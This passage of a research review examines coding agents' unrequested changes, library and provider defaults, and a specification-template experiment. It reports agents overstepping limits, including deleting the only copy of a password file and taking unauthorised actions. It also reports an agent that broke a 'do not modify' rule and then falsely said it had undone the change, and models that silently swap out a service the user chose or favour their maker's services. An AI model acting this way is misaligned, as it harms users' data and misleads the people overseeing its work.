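| A new field, `nullSafe`, in the class `TreeTypeAdapter` | Yes, to store the setting |
| A sixth parameter for the class's constructor, the code that creates an object | Yes, to receive the setting |
| `&& nullSafe` in the check for empty values when reading | Yes |
| `&& nullSafe` in the check for empty values when writing | Yes |
| `annotation.nullSafe()` where Gson creates the converter from the annotation | Yes, to pass the setting on |
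| `true` at a second place that creates a converter | Only because the agent had replaced the old five-parameter constructor |
| Part of a test class, `NullSafeTest`, in place of the file's copyright notice and package declaration | No |

The patch contained the whole repair but failed because the misplaced test class prevented the file from compiling. After a second model removed the test class and restored the top of the file, the patch compiled and passed all of Gson's tests. The detection tool classed the misplacement as a "Move Class" refactoring, but it looks more like a slip while writing a test than a decision to reorganise the library, so the refactoring counts probably include some accidents.

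### Refactoring without end

*Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop when little is left to improve. The test programs were 50 short reference solutions to standard algorithm problems and 10 highly graded student projects. A simulated user asked Codex or Claude Code to refactor each program ten times in a row, without saying what to change or why. Across five models, the agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns.

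The first turn did improve the code, sharply reducing complexity and automated warnings. Later turns hardly changed either measure, and the classes became more dependent on one another as editing went on. An agent with good judgment would therefore have edited at most once and then declined to make further changes. On the algorithm programs, Claude Opus 4.8 first left the code unchanged at turn 3.2 on average, while the three GPT models mostly kept editing until about the tenth turn.

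Before it first stopped, GPT-5.4 had changed 31 times as many lines as the original algorithm programs contained. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, which changed the least, had changed eight times as many by its first stop. Such high ratios are easy to reach in these programs because they had only 13 to 229 lines. In the student projects, which had at least 1,395 lines, the ratios ranged from 0.47 to 0.88.

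Most of the new structure stayed. In the student projects, GPT-5.5 moved code into a new function or class an average of 22.6 times per project and merged one back into the code that called it 0.1 times. On the algorithm programs, GPT-5.4 deleted an average of 13 elements it had added.

Jiang and colleagues report that Opus 4.8 edited the student projects in 71.7% of the turns where it said no change was needed. This figure is less certain than the others because a keyword search identified the statements. Across all models, the search flagged about 597 turns, and the agents edited code in about 167 of them. Every flagged turn with an edit counts as a contradiction, so the count could include turns where an agent tidied one class and reported that the rest needed no changes.

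The simulated user did ask for refactoring every time, and Jiang and colleagues deliberately made it demanding. The experiment shows that agents rarely refuse a pointless request, but it doesn't measure how much they would change if nobody pressed them.

### Where the additions come from

The best-supported explanation in experiments is that models follow the wording of the request. Zhu and colleagues' standard request ended with "Fix and complete my function", which could be taken as an invitation to add things. When they appended "but keep as much of the original code as possible" and changed nothing else, average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and it fell in all 50 combinations of model and setting.

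The added clause removed only a third of the excess, so either the clause was too weak or much of the excess has another source. Jiang and colleagues' results also fit this explanation, but their study did not test a request that specified when the agent should stop.

Training rewards are a second cause with some experimental support. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training favours the attempts that score well. If the score depends only on passing tests, 60 superfluous lines cost nothing. Zhu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with several scoring rules. In their main version, a failed repair scored −0.2 and a working one scored

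reward = 0.1 − excess

A working repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore scored lower than a broken one. With this rule, the trained model's average excess was 0.050, compared with 0.189 when only correctness counted. It also repaired more functions (78.2% versus 73.5%). The test used types of bug that had not appeared in training, so the model had learned more than a list of fixes.

A reward that does not penalize unrequested changes and features can therefore leave many of them in place. This may be why commercial models add them, but that is conjecture because developers do not publish the full details of their rewards. The gap between Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 suggests that how companies train their models makes a difference.

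Tian and colleagues attribute the unrequested refactorings to habits learned from training code. Public repositories are full of bug fixes with refactorings mixed in, so a model trained on them may do the same. None of these studies tested this, for example by training a model on code changes that keep bug fixes and refactorings separate, and the evidence is mixed. The agents' most frequent refactoring, giving a name to part of a longer expression, is common in human code. But the developers who fixed these particular issues more often moved code into a new method, and they refactored more overall. The agent framework also made a difference that training data can't explain. With the same twelve models, 25.9% of patches from the SWE-agent framework contained a refactoring, compared with 14.7% from OpenHands.

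The idea that models have learned to prefer answers that look complete is also conjecture. Jiang and colleagues connect endless refactoring with sycophancy, a model's tendency to put pleasing the user ahead of being right. Earlier research on conversation traces sycophancy to training on human ratings, which can reward agreeable answers. Extra checks, legends and comments make an answer look thorough, but none of these studies compared people's ratings of code with and without them.

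### What reduced the excess

An explicit limit is the cheapest remedy. Zhu and colleagues compared several on one model, Qwen3-14B:

| Instruction added to the request | Functions repaired | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Find the bug first, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
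| Change no more than three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |

The repair rates differ by at most nine functions out of 400, which is too little to show which instruction is best for correctness. Asking for less code did no visible harm, whereas the style prompts in SlopCodeBench lowered the strict solve rate. One likely reason is that the smallest change in these repair tasks is also a correct one, while a new feature needs new code. The three-line limit had the further advantage that no repair needed more than two lines, which a developer with a real bug seldom knows in advance.

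Limits also affect what an agent does outside the code. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless tasks, such as tidying a folder, and recorded actions the user had not authorised. In one scenario, several agents deleted the only copy of a file of passwords along with the rubbish. On 76 tasks in Claude Code, removing an explicit statement of what the agent was allowed to touch raised the rate of unauthorised actions from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6. On a larger and more varied set of tasks, the increase with GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points.

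The framework made a bigger difference. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which tends to ask before it continues. *SNARE* (2026), a later benchmark, recorded overstepping in 19.5% of 10,000 runs, but it concentrated on the scenarios most likely to provoke overstepping.

Agents sometimes ignore an explicit limit. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) covers 547 confirmed failures collected from the public issue trackers of coding tools, and violated constraints were among the most common types. In one case, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code". The agent changed a configuration file anyway, which stopped the system from starting, and then wrongly reported that it had undone the change. Such reports can't show how often agents ignore limits, because people rarely report the times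 when agents follow them.

Another remedy is to clean up the patch afterwards. Tian and colleagues built RefUntangle, a tool that gives a second model the issue, the patch and a list of the refactorings in it. The model keeps the refactorings it classifies as necessary and safe, repairs those it classifies as necessary but unsafe, and removes the rest. DeepSeek-V3.2 classified 46% of the refactorings as unnecessary and Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 58%, but no large group of people checked these classifications.

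Tian and colleagues applied the tool to faulty patches that had not resolved their issues:

| Model that revised the patches | Patches | Compiled before | Compiled after | Newly passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 476 | 19.8% | 29.6% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 370 | 18.9% | 47.0% | 16 |

Many more patches compiled after revision, but few passed all the tests. Tian and colleagues compared the revised patches only with the originals, so some of the gain may come from simply giving a broken patch to a second model rather than from the instructions about refactoring.

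More reasoning does not reliably reduce excess. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, it slightly reduced excess for most models but made GPT-5.5's repairs more complex. When Jiang and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort on one small program, the model kept editing and more often undid its own work. They suggest that automated review could flag edits that change neither behaviour nor any measure of quality, but have not tested this.

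### Additions a reviewer would have wanted

Some of what these studies count as excess is good work. Wang and colleagues told their judges to assume that the human patch was minimal and optimal, so any check that only the agent included counted against it. Human patches are not that reliable. The maintainers in METR's study rejected some that their projects had already accepted.

Zhu and colleagues had a person inspect 100 of the most excessive working repairs. Of these, 79 contained unnecessary edits and 17 were reasonable alternative fixes, so most of the excess was real, at least for small planted bugs.

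Refactoring during a repair can be worthwhile. Human developers do it often, and the first round of refactoring in Jiang and colleagues' experiment improved the code. In Tian and colleagues' data, patches whose refactorings removed something, such as an unused parameter, were more likely to resolve the issue. Hasan and Biswas rate unjustified refactoring at 2 on a severity scale of 1 to 5, well below deleted data or a broken system.

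In the human fix for Gson, the developer also kept the old five-parameter constructor and made it call the new one with `true`. The corrected agent patch passed every test without this, so it would be excess under a strict count of necessary lines. But it lets other code that uses the old constructor keep working, and a careful reviewer would probably have asked for it.

Input checks are harder to judge, because their value depends on where the data comes from. A photo app that accepts files from strangers should check that each file is an image, even if nobody asked for it. In a function that only receives images the app has already checked, the same check adds a branch that never runs. A check can also hide a fault if it returns an empty result when the program should report an error. The agent can judge better whether a check is useful if the user specifies which data the program can trust.

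## Why assistants keep choosing the same languages, libraries and services

Even an agent that adds nothing unnecessary has to choose the technology it builds with. For the photo app, that means a storage service and probably a library or two. A user who can't program usually lets the agent choose the programming language too.

### The same few libraries, and mostly Python

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) gave programming tasks that named no library to eight models, now old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The main test used 525 tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of Python problems with reference solutions, and the prompt told the model to use at least one external library. All eight models used the same three libraries most often: NumPy for numerical work, pandas for tables and Matplotlib for charts.

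In 35–45% of the tasks for which a model imported NumPy, the reference solution did not use it. This is a loose measure of unnecessary use, since a good solution can differ from the reference. The prompts included an instruction to use a library, but when Twist and colleagues dropped it for two of the models, the choice of libraries hardly changed. Only an instruction to use Python's built-in modules unless an external library was strictly necessary clearly reduced the number of external libraries, and those the models still used came from the same small group.

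Each model used between 32 and 39 libraries across all the tasks, which Twist and colleagues see as a lack of diversity. But the reference solutions used only 34, so the tasks may explain the narrow range. Their comparisons of rival libraries are better evidence. When writing the initial code for a web server, the models used Flask (2010) in 88% of responses and FastAPI (2018) in 9%, although FastAPI was gaining GitHub stars much faster. For a web scraper, a program that collects data from web pages, all eight models used Requests and BeautifulSoup in all of their 100 responses.

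Twist and colleagues found that each model used Python 90–97% of the time on tasks that named no programming language. Most of these tasks were short exercises, for which Python is a sensible choice. The researchers therefore also asked for the initial code for five projects that need speed or close control of the machine, such as a low-latency trading platform. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. No model ever used Rust, a fast language designed to prevent memory errors. The researchers did not run the programs to check whether they were too slow.

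The models usually recommended a different language from the one they used. When Twist and colleagues asked for a ranking of languages for the same projects, the top-ranked language was the model's most-used one in only 7 of 40 cases. For the trading platform, GPT-4o-mini ranked C++ first and Python fifth, but wrote Python in all 100 responses. When the prompt told it to rank the languages before writing code and use the ranking, it wrote C++ every time. The model could evidently make a better choice, but did not do so when simply asked for code.

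### What Claude Code installs when nobody names a tool

For *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code 2,430 requests, such as "add user authentication", in four new projects. No request named a tool. Their research group, Amplifying, repeated the requests with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 for *What Fable Actually Chooses*. Amplifying sells private benchmarks to companies that make developer tools, so it has an interest in showing that these choices matter.

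| Need | Top choice, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Top choice, Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated testing and release | GitHub Actions, 94% | GitHub Actions, 100% |
| Payments | Stripe, 91% | Stripe, 100% |
| Ready-made interface parts | shadcn/ui, 90% | shadcn/ui, 52% |
| File storage | Amazon S3, 33% | Amazon S3, 30% |
| User login | Custom code, 48% | Custom code, 64% |
| Caching (keeping results for reuse) | Redis, 42% | Custom code, 57% |

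Models choose some of these tools almost every time, but the default isn't always the oldest or best-known option. In the first study, the models mentioned Redux, a widely used library for managing data in web interfaces, 23 times but never made it their main choice. In one project, Fable 5 chose the newer database library Drizzle 13 times and the more established Prisma once. The models in the study by Twist and colleagues tended to choose older libraries, so newer models may default to more recent ones.

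The newer models also write more of the code themselves. Custom code made up 11–14% of choices for the three earlier models and about 21% for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. When asked to "add caching", Sonnet 4.5 planned to use Redis, a separate program that several servers can share. Fable 5 wrote a small cache inside the application and explained that this suited a program running as a single process. That is simpler and, for this project, probably better. But if the application later runs on several servers, each will have its own cache, and one may return outdated results after another has been updated. All 16 of Fable 5's custom caches came with a note naming Redis as the later replacement. A specification that states how many servers the program will run on would settle which kind of cache to use from the start.

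An agent may also avoid a service because it can't create an account. In one browser application, Fable 5 wrote its own login system and explained that Supabase, a hosted service, needs an account and keys that only the user can create. The result works as a demonstration, but login code that runs only in the browser can't protect data on a server. A user who wants a hosted service can help by naming it and having the account ready.

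### A lean towards the model maker's own services

Google, Amazon and several other companies sell both models and the cloud services that generated code can use. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, tested whether their models favour those services. They devised 20 scenarios, such as storing files or turning speech into text, for which several companies offer comparable services. Ten models had ties to a provider in the test: Google, Amazon, IBM, Alibaba, or OpenAI together with Microsoft. Three models from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI had none and served as the comparison. For each scenario, Catal and colleagues calculated

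lean = share of the model's output that uses its maker's services − the same share for the unaffiliated models

and then averaged the results. One scenario, in which programs send each other messages, shows why the subtraction matters. Amazon's models used an Amazon service, while all the others used Google Cloud Pub/Sub. Google's models show no lean here, because the unaffiliated models made the same choice. The usual name for this kind of messaging is "pub/sub", so the wording of the task may itself have pointed to Google's product.

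Six of the ten models had a statistically significant lean when they answered a single prompt. Catal and colleagues also had seven of them build a ten-file project as agents, and all seven leaned towards their makers. These had the largest leans:

| Model | Lean in single answers | Lean as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.8 points | 39.2 points |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 12.2 points | 30.8 points |
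| GPT-5.4 Mini | 7.9 points | 18.2 points |

The first choice often carried over to the rest of the project. Four of the ten files did unrelated jobs, such as translating or summarising text. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, 90.3% of its choices in those four files were also Google services. This figure has no comparison group, so it includes cases where the model would have chosen Google anyway. Staying with one provider has advantages, such as a single account and bill, but each file that depends on the provider makes it harder to leave.

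Catal and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of intent. For example, a company may have trained its model on more of its own documentation. Other cases look more like product design. Amplifying (2026) found that OpenAI's Dots uses OpenAI's own platform by default when it builds apps.

### Services replaced in existing code

Models sometimes override a choice the user has already made. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) describe how one of them asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug a voice-control program that used Dragonfly, an open-source tool. The program was only missing some variables, but the model rewrote it to use Google Speech Recognition, a paid service. GPT-3.5 Turbo fixed the same program and kept Dragonfly.

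Zhang and colleagues tested seven models and found such replacements in 2.0% of responses to requests that included code (11,582 of 571,057). The rate was only 0.3% for adding tests or new functions, and was highest for debugging and for translating Python into Java. Some of the Java replacements may have been unavoidable, if the original service had no Java version.

Replacements are rare but easy to miss. In a separate test, 87% of participants didn't notice that the service had changed. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so current agents may replace services less often.

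### How a default arises

When a specification doesn't name a library, the model picks one that is common in similar code, just as it fills in an unstated upload limit with a common value. The choice tends to come early, because a Python file normally begins by importing its libraries. Once the file imports NumPy, the model is most likely to continue with code that uses it. The same process could explain why an agent that starts with one cloud provider keeps using it in later files.

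The most obvious source of these habits is how often each tool appears in the training data. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) argues that models favour popular technologies because they learn from huge collections of public code. Documentation and tutorials probably strengthen this preference, since they name tasks alongside the tools used for them. A model trained on thousands of tutorials about scraping the web with BeautifulSoup needs little more than the words "web scraper" to predict the library. In the same way, familiar wording can lead a model to produce a familiar but wrong algorithm.

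Frequency does not fully explain these choices. Twist and colleagues argue that public code contains too little Python to account for shares above 90%, and suspect that model developers favour it when selecting training data or fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues compared cloud providers' market shares with their shares of the models' cloud-hosting code. Amazon had 32% of the market and appeared in over 30% of the code, while Microsoft Azure had 23% of the market and appeared in only 2% of the code. However, market share is only a rough guide to how much code exists for a service, and none of these researchers could inspect the commercial models' training data. Ong and Vikati add that a tool chosen 90% of the time may be better than its rivals.

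The files already in a project can outweigh an assistant's usual choice. In Ong and Vikati's study, the models always recommended Vercel for hosting the JavaScript web projects, but recommended Railway for the Python project in 82% of cases. For file storage, they most often chose Vercel's own service in a project that used the Next.js framework, a local folder in the Python project and Amazon S3 in a browser application. If a photo app's specification doesn't say where to store pictures, they could therefore end up in any of these three places, depending on the framework.

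Coding agents seldom have to choose a library when they work on an established project. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 changes that agents proposed to 1,832 open-source projects. Only 1.3% added a new external library to a project's list of dependencies. The agents' code imported 3,988 different external libraries, which Twist and Zhang contrast with the narrow range that models used in earlier tests. Most of that variety probably comes from the projects, since agents tend to import what a project already uses.

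### What it takes to change a default

The surest way to get an assistant to use a particular tool is to name it. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents used uv, a tool that installs Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when the project's instruction file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't.

Zhang and colleagues tested several instructions against the replacement of services, using a set of prompts that included many known to trigger it. These are the averages for the seven models:

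| Instruction added to the request | Responses that replaced the user's service |
|---|---|
| None | 29.9% |
| Answer from a fair and objective perspective | 43.6% |
| Do not change the service in the code | 19.9% |
| Use this particular service | 10.0% |

A general request for fairness led to more replacements, and one in ten responses replaced the service even when the request named it. Existing code is therefore a strong hint about which service to use, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will keep it. A developer who wants to keep a service should also name it in the request.

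Describing what the program needs doesn't always work either. The prompt for the trading platform asked for low latency, and most of the models still wrote Python. Asking for a comparison of languages before any code was written helped. The two models that Twist and colleagues tested this way mostly used the language they had ranked first. Listing alternatives is less dependable. When Catal and colleagues showed agents the documentation of several providers, Nova Pro's lean fell from 51.0 to 10.6 points, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 13.1 to 19.6.

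A ban on a tool, like Anthropic's ban on common typefaces, may only lead the assistant to the next most common choice, so a ban is more useful when it comes with a replacement, as in "no new libraries; use the built-in modules". How well bans work compared with preferences is still unknown. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (Lulla and Zhang, 2026) describes a registered experiment that will compare preferences, prohibitions, and lists of approved and blocked libraries in Claude Code and Codex. The experiment will also check whether the agents report the libraries they add. An agent asked for a login system may install a password library without mentioning it, and the developer may not find out until a security audit.

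### When the popular choice is the right one

Models write better code in popular languages. Gu and colleagues gave five models 3,011 algorithm problems in nine languages, and the success rates were significantly higher in mainstream languages than in niche ones, where much of the code did not compile. A developer who insists on an unusual language may therefore get a worse program, even if the language is better in theory. Well-established libraries also have more documentation, and more people can maintain code that uses them.

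The alternative to a popular library is often custom code. Lulla and Zhang point out that every external library brings licence terms, possible security holes and updates. Custom code avoids these, but nobody outside the project will fix its bugs. It may be a good choice for a small cache, but it is much riskier for a login system.

A popular default can be wrong for the task, as Python probably is for a trading system where microseconds matter. It can also be out of date, because a model's training data ends months before people use the model and contains years of older code. And if many projects get the same library from the same model, a security hole in that library affects all of them.

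Gu and colleagues also suspect a feedback loop: popular technologies get better AI support, attract more users and so make up more of the next model's training data. Their experiment shows the difference in support but not the rest of the loop. Claude Code's choices include newer tools, which suggests that defaults can change.

For a single project, the specification should generally name the choices that would be hard to change later. The photo app's resizing library is easy to replace, so the agent's default will usually do. Moving a million stored pictures to another provider is hard, so the developer should choose the provider before the agent does.

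## An experiment with 72 developers and three levels of specification

Naming a library or a service settles one choice, but a program's behavior depends on many more, and developers have to notice a choice before they can specify it. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) tested whether a template helps with this. In the experiment, 72 developers wrote programs with ChatGPT. A third wrote no specification, a third filled in a light template, and a third filled in a full one.

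### Tasks, templates and tests

In the previous five years, all the participants had taken a course in requirements engineering, the discipline of working out and writing down what software has to do. Onagh and Nayebi assigned them to the three groups at random, balancing for self-reported Python skill and experience with language models. Each participant did one of two Python tasks, either suggesting start times for a meeting or checking whether limited resources could satisfy a set of requests. Everyone with the same task got the same short description.

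| Section of the template | Light | Full |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes |
| Constraints | Yes | Yes |
| Acceptance criteria | Yes | No |
| Assumptions | Yes | No |
| Functional requirements | No | Yes |
| Invariants | No | Yes |
| Negative requirements | No | Yes |
| Edge cases | No | Yes |
| Tie-breaking rules | No | Yes |

The participants used GPT-4o through the free version of ChatGPT. They also had to write at least five tests, confirm that their program passed them, and predict how it would do on hidden tests. Then they received a new requirement, revised the program and made another prediction. They got no feedback at any point. Participants with a template had to update their specification before adding new behaviour to the code.

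Onagh and Nayebi ran every program against 33 hidden tests per task. They had written the tests in advance, based on the description and on "plausible domain rules", which are rules one would reasonably expect such a program to follow.

### What the meeting task leaves unstated

In the meeting task, a function receives the day's events and the length of the meeting, and returns a list of possible start times. These should respect "typical working hours" and not conflict with an event. If no time is suitable, the list should be empty.

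A real product has to be more definite. Microsoft's *user: findMeetingTimes*, the documentation of a similar function for Outlook calendars, gives the default working hours as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m., Monday to Friday, in the mailbox's time zone, and the default meeting length as 30 minutes. The function lists the times most likely to suit everyone first, and puts equally likely ones in chronological order.

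The experiment's description leaves most such rules open. The tests in this table are invented, but they show how each gap could turn into a failure:

| Open question | What a program might do | Test it would fail | Template section that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the working day start? | Offer 08:00 | The first time on an empty day is 09:00 | Constraints |
| Must the meeting also end within working hours? | Check only the start | With a 17:00 finish, a one-hour meeting cannot start at 16:30 | Invariants |
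| How far apart are the start times? | Offer one every 30 minutes | 09:15 is in the list | Outputs |
| Can a meeting start the moment an event ends? | Leave out 11:00 after an event that ends at 11:00 | 11:00 is in the list | Edge cases |
| What if two events overlap each other? | Treat the time after the later-starting event as free | No suggested meeting overlaps any event | Invariants, edge cases |
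| In what order do the times appear? | Follow the order of the events it received | The earliest time comes first | Tie-breaking rules |

A common way to find free time is to sort events by start time and treat the time between the end of one and the start of the next as free. Overlapping events can break this method. If one event runs from 09:00 to 12:00 and another from 10:00 to 11:00, the program starts the next free period at 11:00, although the first event lasts until noon. The description already forbids conflicts, but a developer who has written down that events may overlap is more likely to test that case.

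A template can prompt the developer to specify when the working day starts and ends, but it can't reveal which hours the hidden tests expect. A program that follows a clear specification of 08:00 to 18:00 would still fail a test based on 09:00 to 17:00. Some failures in the experiment may therefore come from reasonable choices that differed from the researchers'. The description also doesn't give the function's name or the format of an event, so mismatched interfaces could have caused failures unless the researchers adapted the tests to each program.

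### Failures in the first version

Onagh and Nayebi labelled each hidden test with the type of failure it was meant to detect. The percentages show how many of the tests of each type failed:

| Result | No specification | Light template | Full template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of failed tests, out of 33 | 21.54 | 19.67 | 11.38 |
| Programs that passed every test | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
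| Omitted constraints | 76.5% | 71.1% | 51.4% |
| Violated invariants | 92.7% | 85.4% | 31.5% |
| Unsupported assumptions | 58.3% | 49.5% | 23.6% |
| Edge-case failures | 48.2% | 47.9% | 31.0% |
| Tie-breaking failures | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |

Compared with no specification, the light template reduced failures by 8.7% and the full template by 47.2%. Violated invariants fell most, by about two thirds. Tie-breaking failures disappeared even with the light template. It has no section for tie-breaking rules, but developers are asked to specify the order of outputs in its outputs section, which was probably enough to prevent these failures.

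Even with the full template, the programs failed about a third of the tests, and only one passed them all. Yet the participants had confirmed that every program passed their own tests, so those tests evidently missed a lot.

This may be partly because many of the written rules never reached the model. Participants with the full template mentioned 60% of their specified items in their prompts, and those with the light template mentioned 45%. Participants who reused more of their specification had fewer failures (14.06 versus 19.46), but the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A coding agent that reads the whole specification from a file would receive every rule, although it might not follow them all.

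The number and length of prompts do not explain the full template's advantage. When Onagh and Nayebi adjusted for both, the results hardly changed.

### After the requirement changed

In the second phase, the meeting function had to stop suggesting start times after 15:00 on Fridays. The original description provides no date, so the developer first has to decide how the program will determine which day it is. If it reads the date from the events, it cannot identify a Friday with no events. In the resource task, at least one resource now had to remain unused.

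Changes like these can cause regressions, which Onagh and Nayebi counted as tests that a program passed before the change and failed after it. Only eight of the 72 programs had regressions, four in the full-template group and two in each of the other groups. Onagh and Nayebi describe regressions under the full template as more frequent but shallower.

The reported averages imply very small totals. Each of the four full-template programs lost one passing test, as did each of the two programs written without a specification. The two light-template programs lost nine between them. The full-template regressions were therefore smaller only than those of the two light-template programs. The full-template programs also had more passing tests to lose. Eight cases are too few to show whether a detailed specification makes later changes safer.

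### How well participants judged their own code

Participants predicted their results on a five-point scale, which Onagh and Nayebi converted to percentages. The gaps in the table are their figures. The pass rates are calculated from the published averages, assuming each point on the scale covers 20 percentage points. For the first version, the calculated rates match the failure counts to within one percentage point.

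| Version | Group | Predicted pass rate | Actual pass rate | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | No specification | 58% | 35% | +22.8 |
| | Light template | 45% | 40% | +5.7 |
| | Full template | 43% | 66% | −22.2 |
| Revised | No specification | 63% | 40% | +22.7 |
| | Light template | 56% | 73% | −17.4 |
| | Full template | 56% | 74% | −18.2 |

Without a specification, participants expected their programs to pass far more tests than they did. With the full template, they underestimated by almost the same amount. Onagh and Nayebi call this better calibration, but on average the light-template group judged its first programs most accurately. Underestimating is usually safer, though, because it leads to unnecessary checking rather than the release of a faulty program.

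The light-template group's programs passed about 40% of the tests at first and about 73% after revision, almost the same as the full-template group's. Onagh and Nayebi's conclusion that a light structure barely helps therefore holds only for the first version. They also present the change in this group's gap as a further reduction in overconfidence, but the group's predictions rose. The gap turned negative because the programs had improved even more.

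It is unclear why the light-template group caught up. Updating the specification may have led those developers to notice rules they had missed the first time. The group without a specification had nothing to update, and its programs improved by only about five points.

Other studies suggest that people are poor at spotting faults in generated code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion, a line of code that checks whether a condition holds. The programmers recognised correct assertions 74% of the time but incorrect ones only 49% of the time, about the same as guessing. Their confidence was around 4 out of 5 in both cases.

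One incorrect assertion was meant to check whether any two numbers in a list were closer together than a given limit. It compared only numbers with different values, so it missed identical numbers, whose difference is zero. Explanations in plain language didn't improve the programmers' judgement overall, and poor explanations made them more confident than they were with no explanation. A developer who has a model turn a specification's written rules into tests still has to judge whether the tests are right.

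In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), software engineering students rated 82.2% of 962 AI outputs as perfect. These ratings reflect only the flaws the students noticed.

### Which kinds of requirement mattered

Onagh and Nayebi also recorded which kinds of requirement each specification contained and used odds ratios to relate them to the test results. The odds of passing are the number of passed tests divided by the number of failed ones. The odds ratio divides the odds for specifications with a certain kind of requirement by the odds for those without it. A ratio above 1 means that programs passed a larger share of tests when the specification contained that kind of requirement.

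| Kind of requirement | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Functional requirements | 2.80 | 2.29–3.44 |
| Invariants | 2.62 | 2.14–3.21 |
| Negative requirements | 2.62 | 2.14–3.21 |
| Tie-breaking rules | 1.99 | 1.62–2.44 |
| Exception handling | 1.48 | 1.20–1.83 |
| Constraints | 1.36 | 0.68–2.72 |
| Acceptance criteria | 0.37 | 0.30–0.45 |

The list looks like a ranking of what to write first, with acceptance criteria doing harm. However, the same numbers come out of a simple comparison of the two templates:

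- Full template: 21.62 passed ÷ 11.38 failed = odds of 1.90
- Light template: 13.33 passed ÷ 19.67 failed = odds of 0.68
- Full compared with light: an odds ratio of 2.80

This is exactly the ratio for functional requirements, which have a section only in the full template. The ratio therefore shows that people with the full template did better, but not which section helped them. The confidence interval also matches if all 1,584 test results from the two groups count as independent. These results aren't independent, because one mistake can make a program fail several tests, so the true uncertainty is larger.

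Only the light template has a section for acceptance criteria, so their result is the same comparison in reverse, and 1 divided by 2.80 is 0.36, close to the reported 0.37. Onagh and Nayebi suggest that acceptance criteria may be more common in harder specifications. The choice of template is a simpler explanation, since both groups had the same tasks. The result is not a reason for developers to leave acceptance criteria out.

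The ratio for constraints is uncertain because nearly every specification contained some. Inputs and outputs appeared in both templates, so the experiment can't measure their value, though they may matter a great deal. *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2026) found that when a model improved prompts for programming tasks, 44% of the improved prompts clarified the format of inputs or outputs. This figure doesn't measure how much each clarification helped.

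The experiment supports the full template as a whole. To find out which sections matter, researchers would have to remove them one at a time, which is closer to what benchmark experiments on prompt detail do.

### How far the result holds

A simple comparison of the three groups' average failures in the first version gave p < 0.001, so chance alone would very rarely produce differences this large. In a second analysis, which adjusted for the task, programs written with the full template had an estimated 0.48 times as many failures as those written without a specification (p = 0.029). But a study that makes many comparisons will find some differences by chance, and correcting for this raised the p-value to 0.205, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

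The adjusted estimate is also surprisingly uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.93. The paper's other figures imply that the number of failures typically varied by about five among programs in the same group. With 24 programs per group, chance would normally make the group averages differ by one or two failures, but they differed by about ten. The adjusted model may have allowed for much more variation than there was. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the full template's advantage in the first version, even though the corrected result is not significant.

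The design of the tests is a more serious concern. The full template has sections for constraints, invariants, edge cases and tie-breaking rules, and four of the five types of hidden test check for failures in these same areas. This favours the full template, because it directed developers' attention to what the researchers would later measure. The template didn't give them the answers, though, and its benefit went beyond the matching sections. Unsupported assumptions fell by 59.5%, even though only the light template has a section for assumptions. The tests measured only behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show whether the full template made the code simpler or easier to change.

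The participants' training also limits how far the result generalizes. They had learned what an invariant is, and someone who hasn't may leave the template's invariants section empty or fill it with vague wishes. The template made them plan before they wrote any code, and Onagh and Nayebi acknowledge that their result reflects this planning as well as the text the model received.

A ready-made list of rules removes the developer's planning from the comparison. Dhuri (2026), in *Specification Before Generation*, gave five recent models 50 programming tasks, such as calculating a refund, with and without the same 267-word list. The rules included avoiding ordinary floating-point numbers for money, because they introduce rounding errors, and making sure that a repeated payment request doesn't charge the customer twice. With the list, defects of the kinds it covered fell from 148 to 23.

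Dhuri's checks looked for the same faults that the text warned about, but a security scanner developed independently of the study found a similar drop, from 53 problems to 11. The study did not test whether the programs did what the tasks required, and Dhuri has written a book promoting the method. The extra text may also have made the models reason more before writing code. Even so, the results suggest that written rules can help without any planning by the developer.

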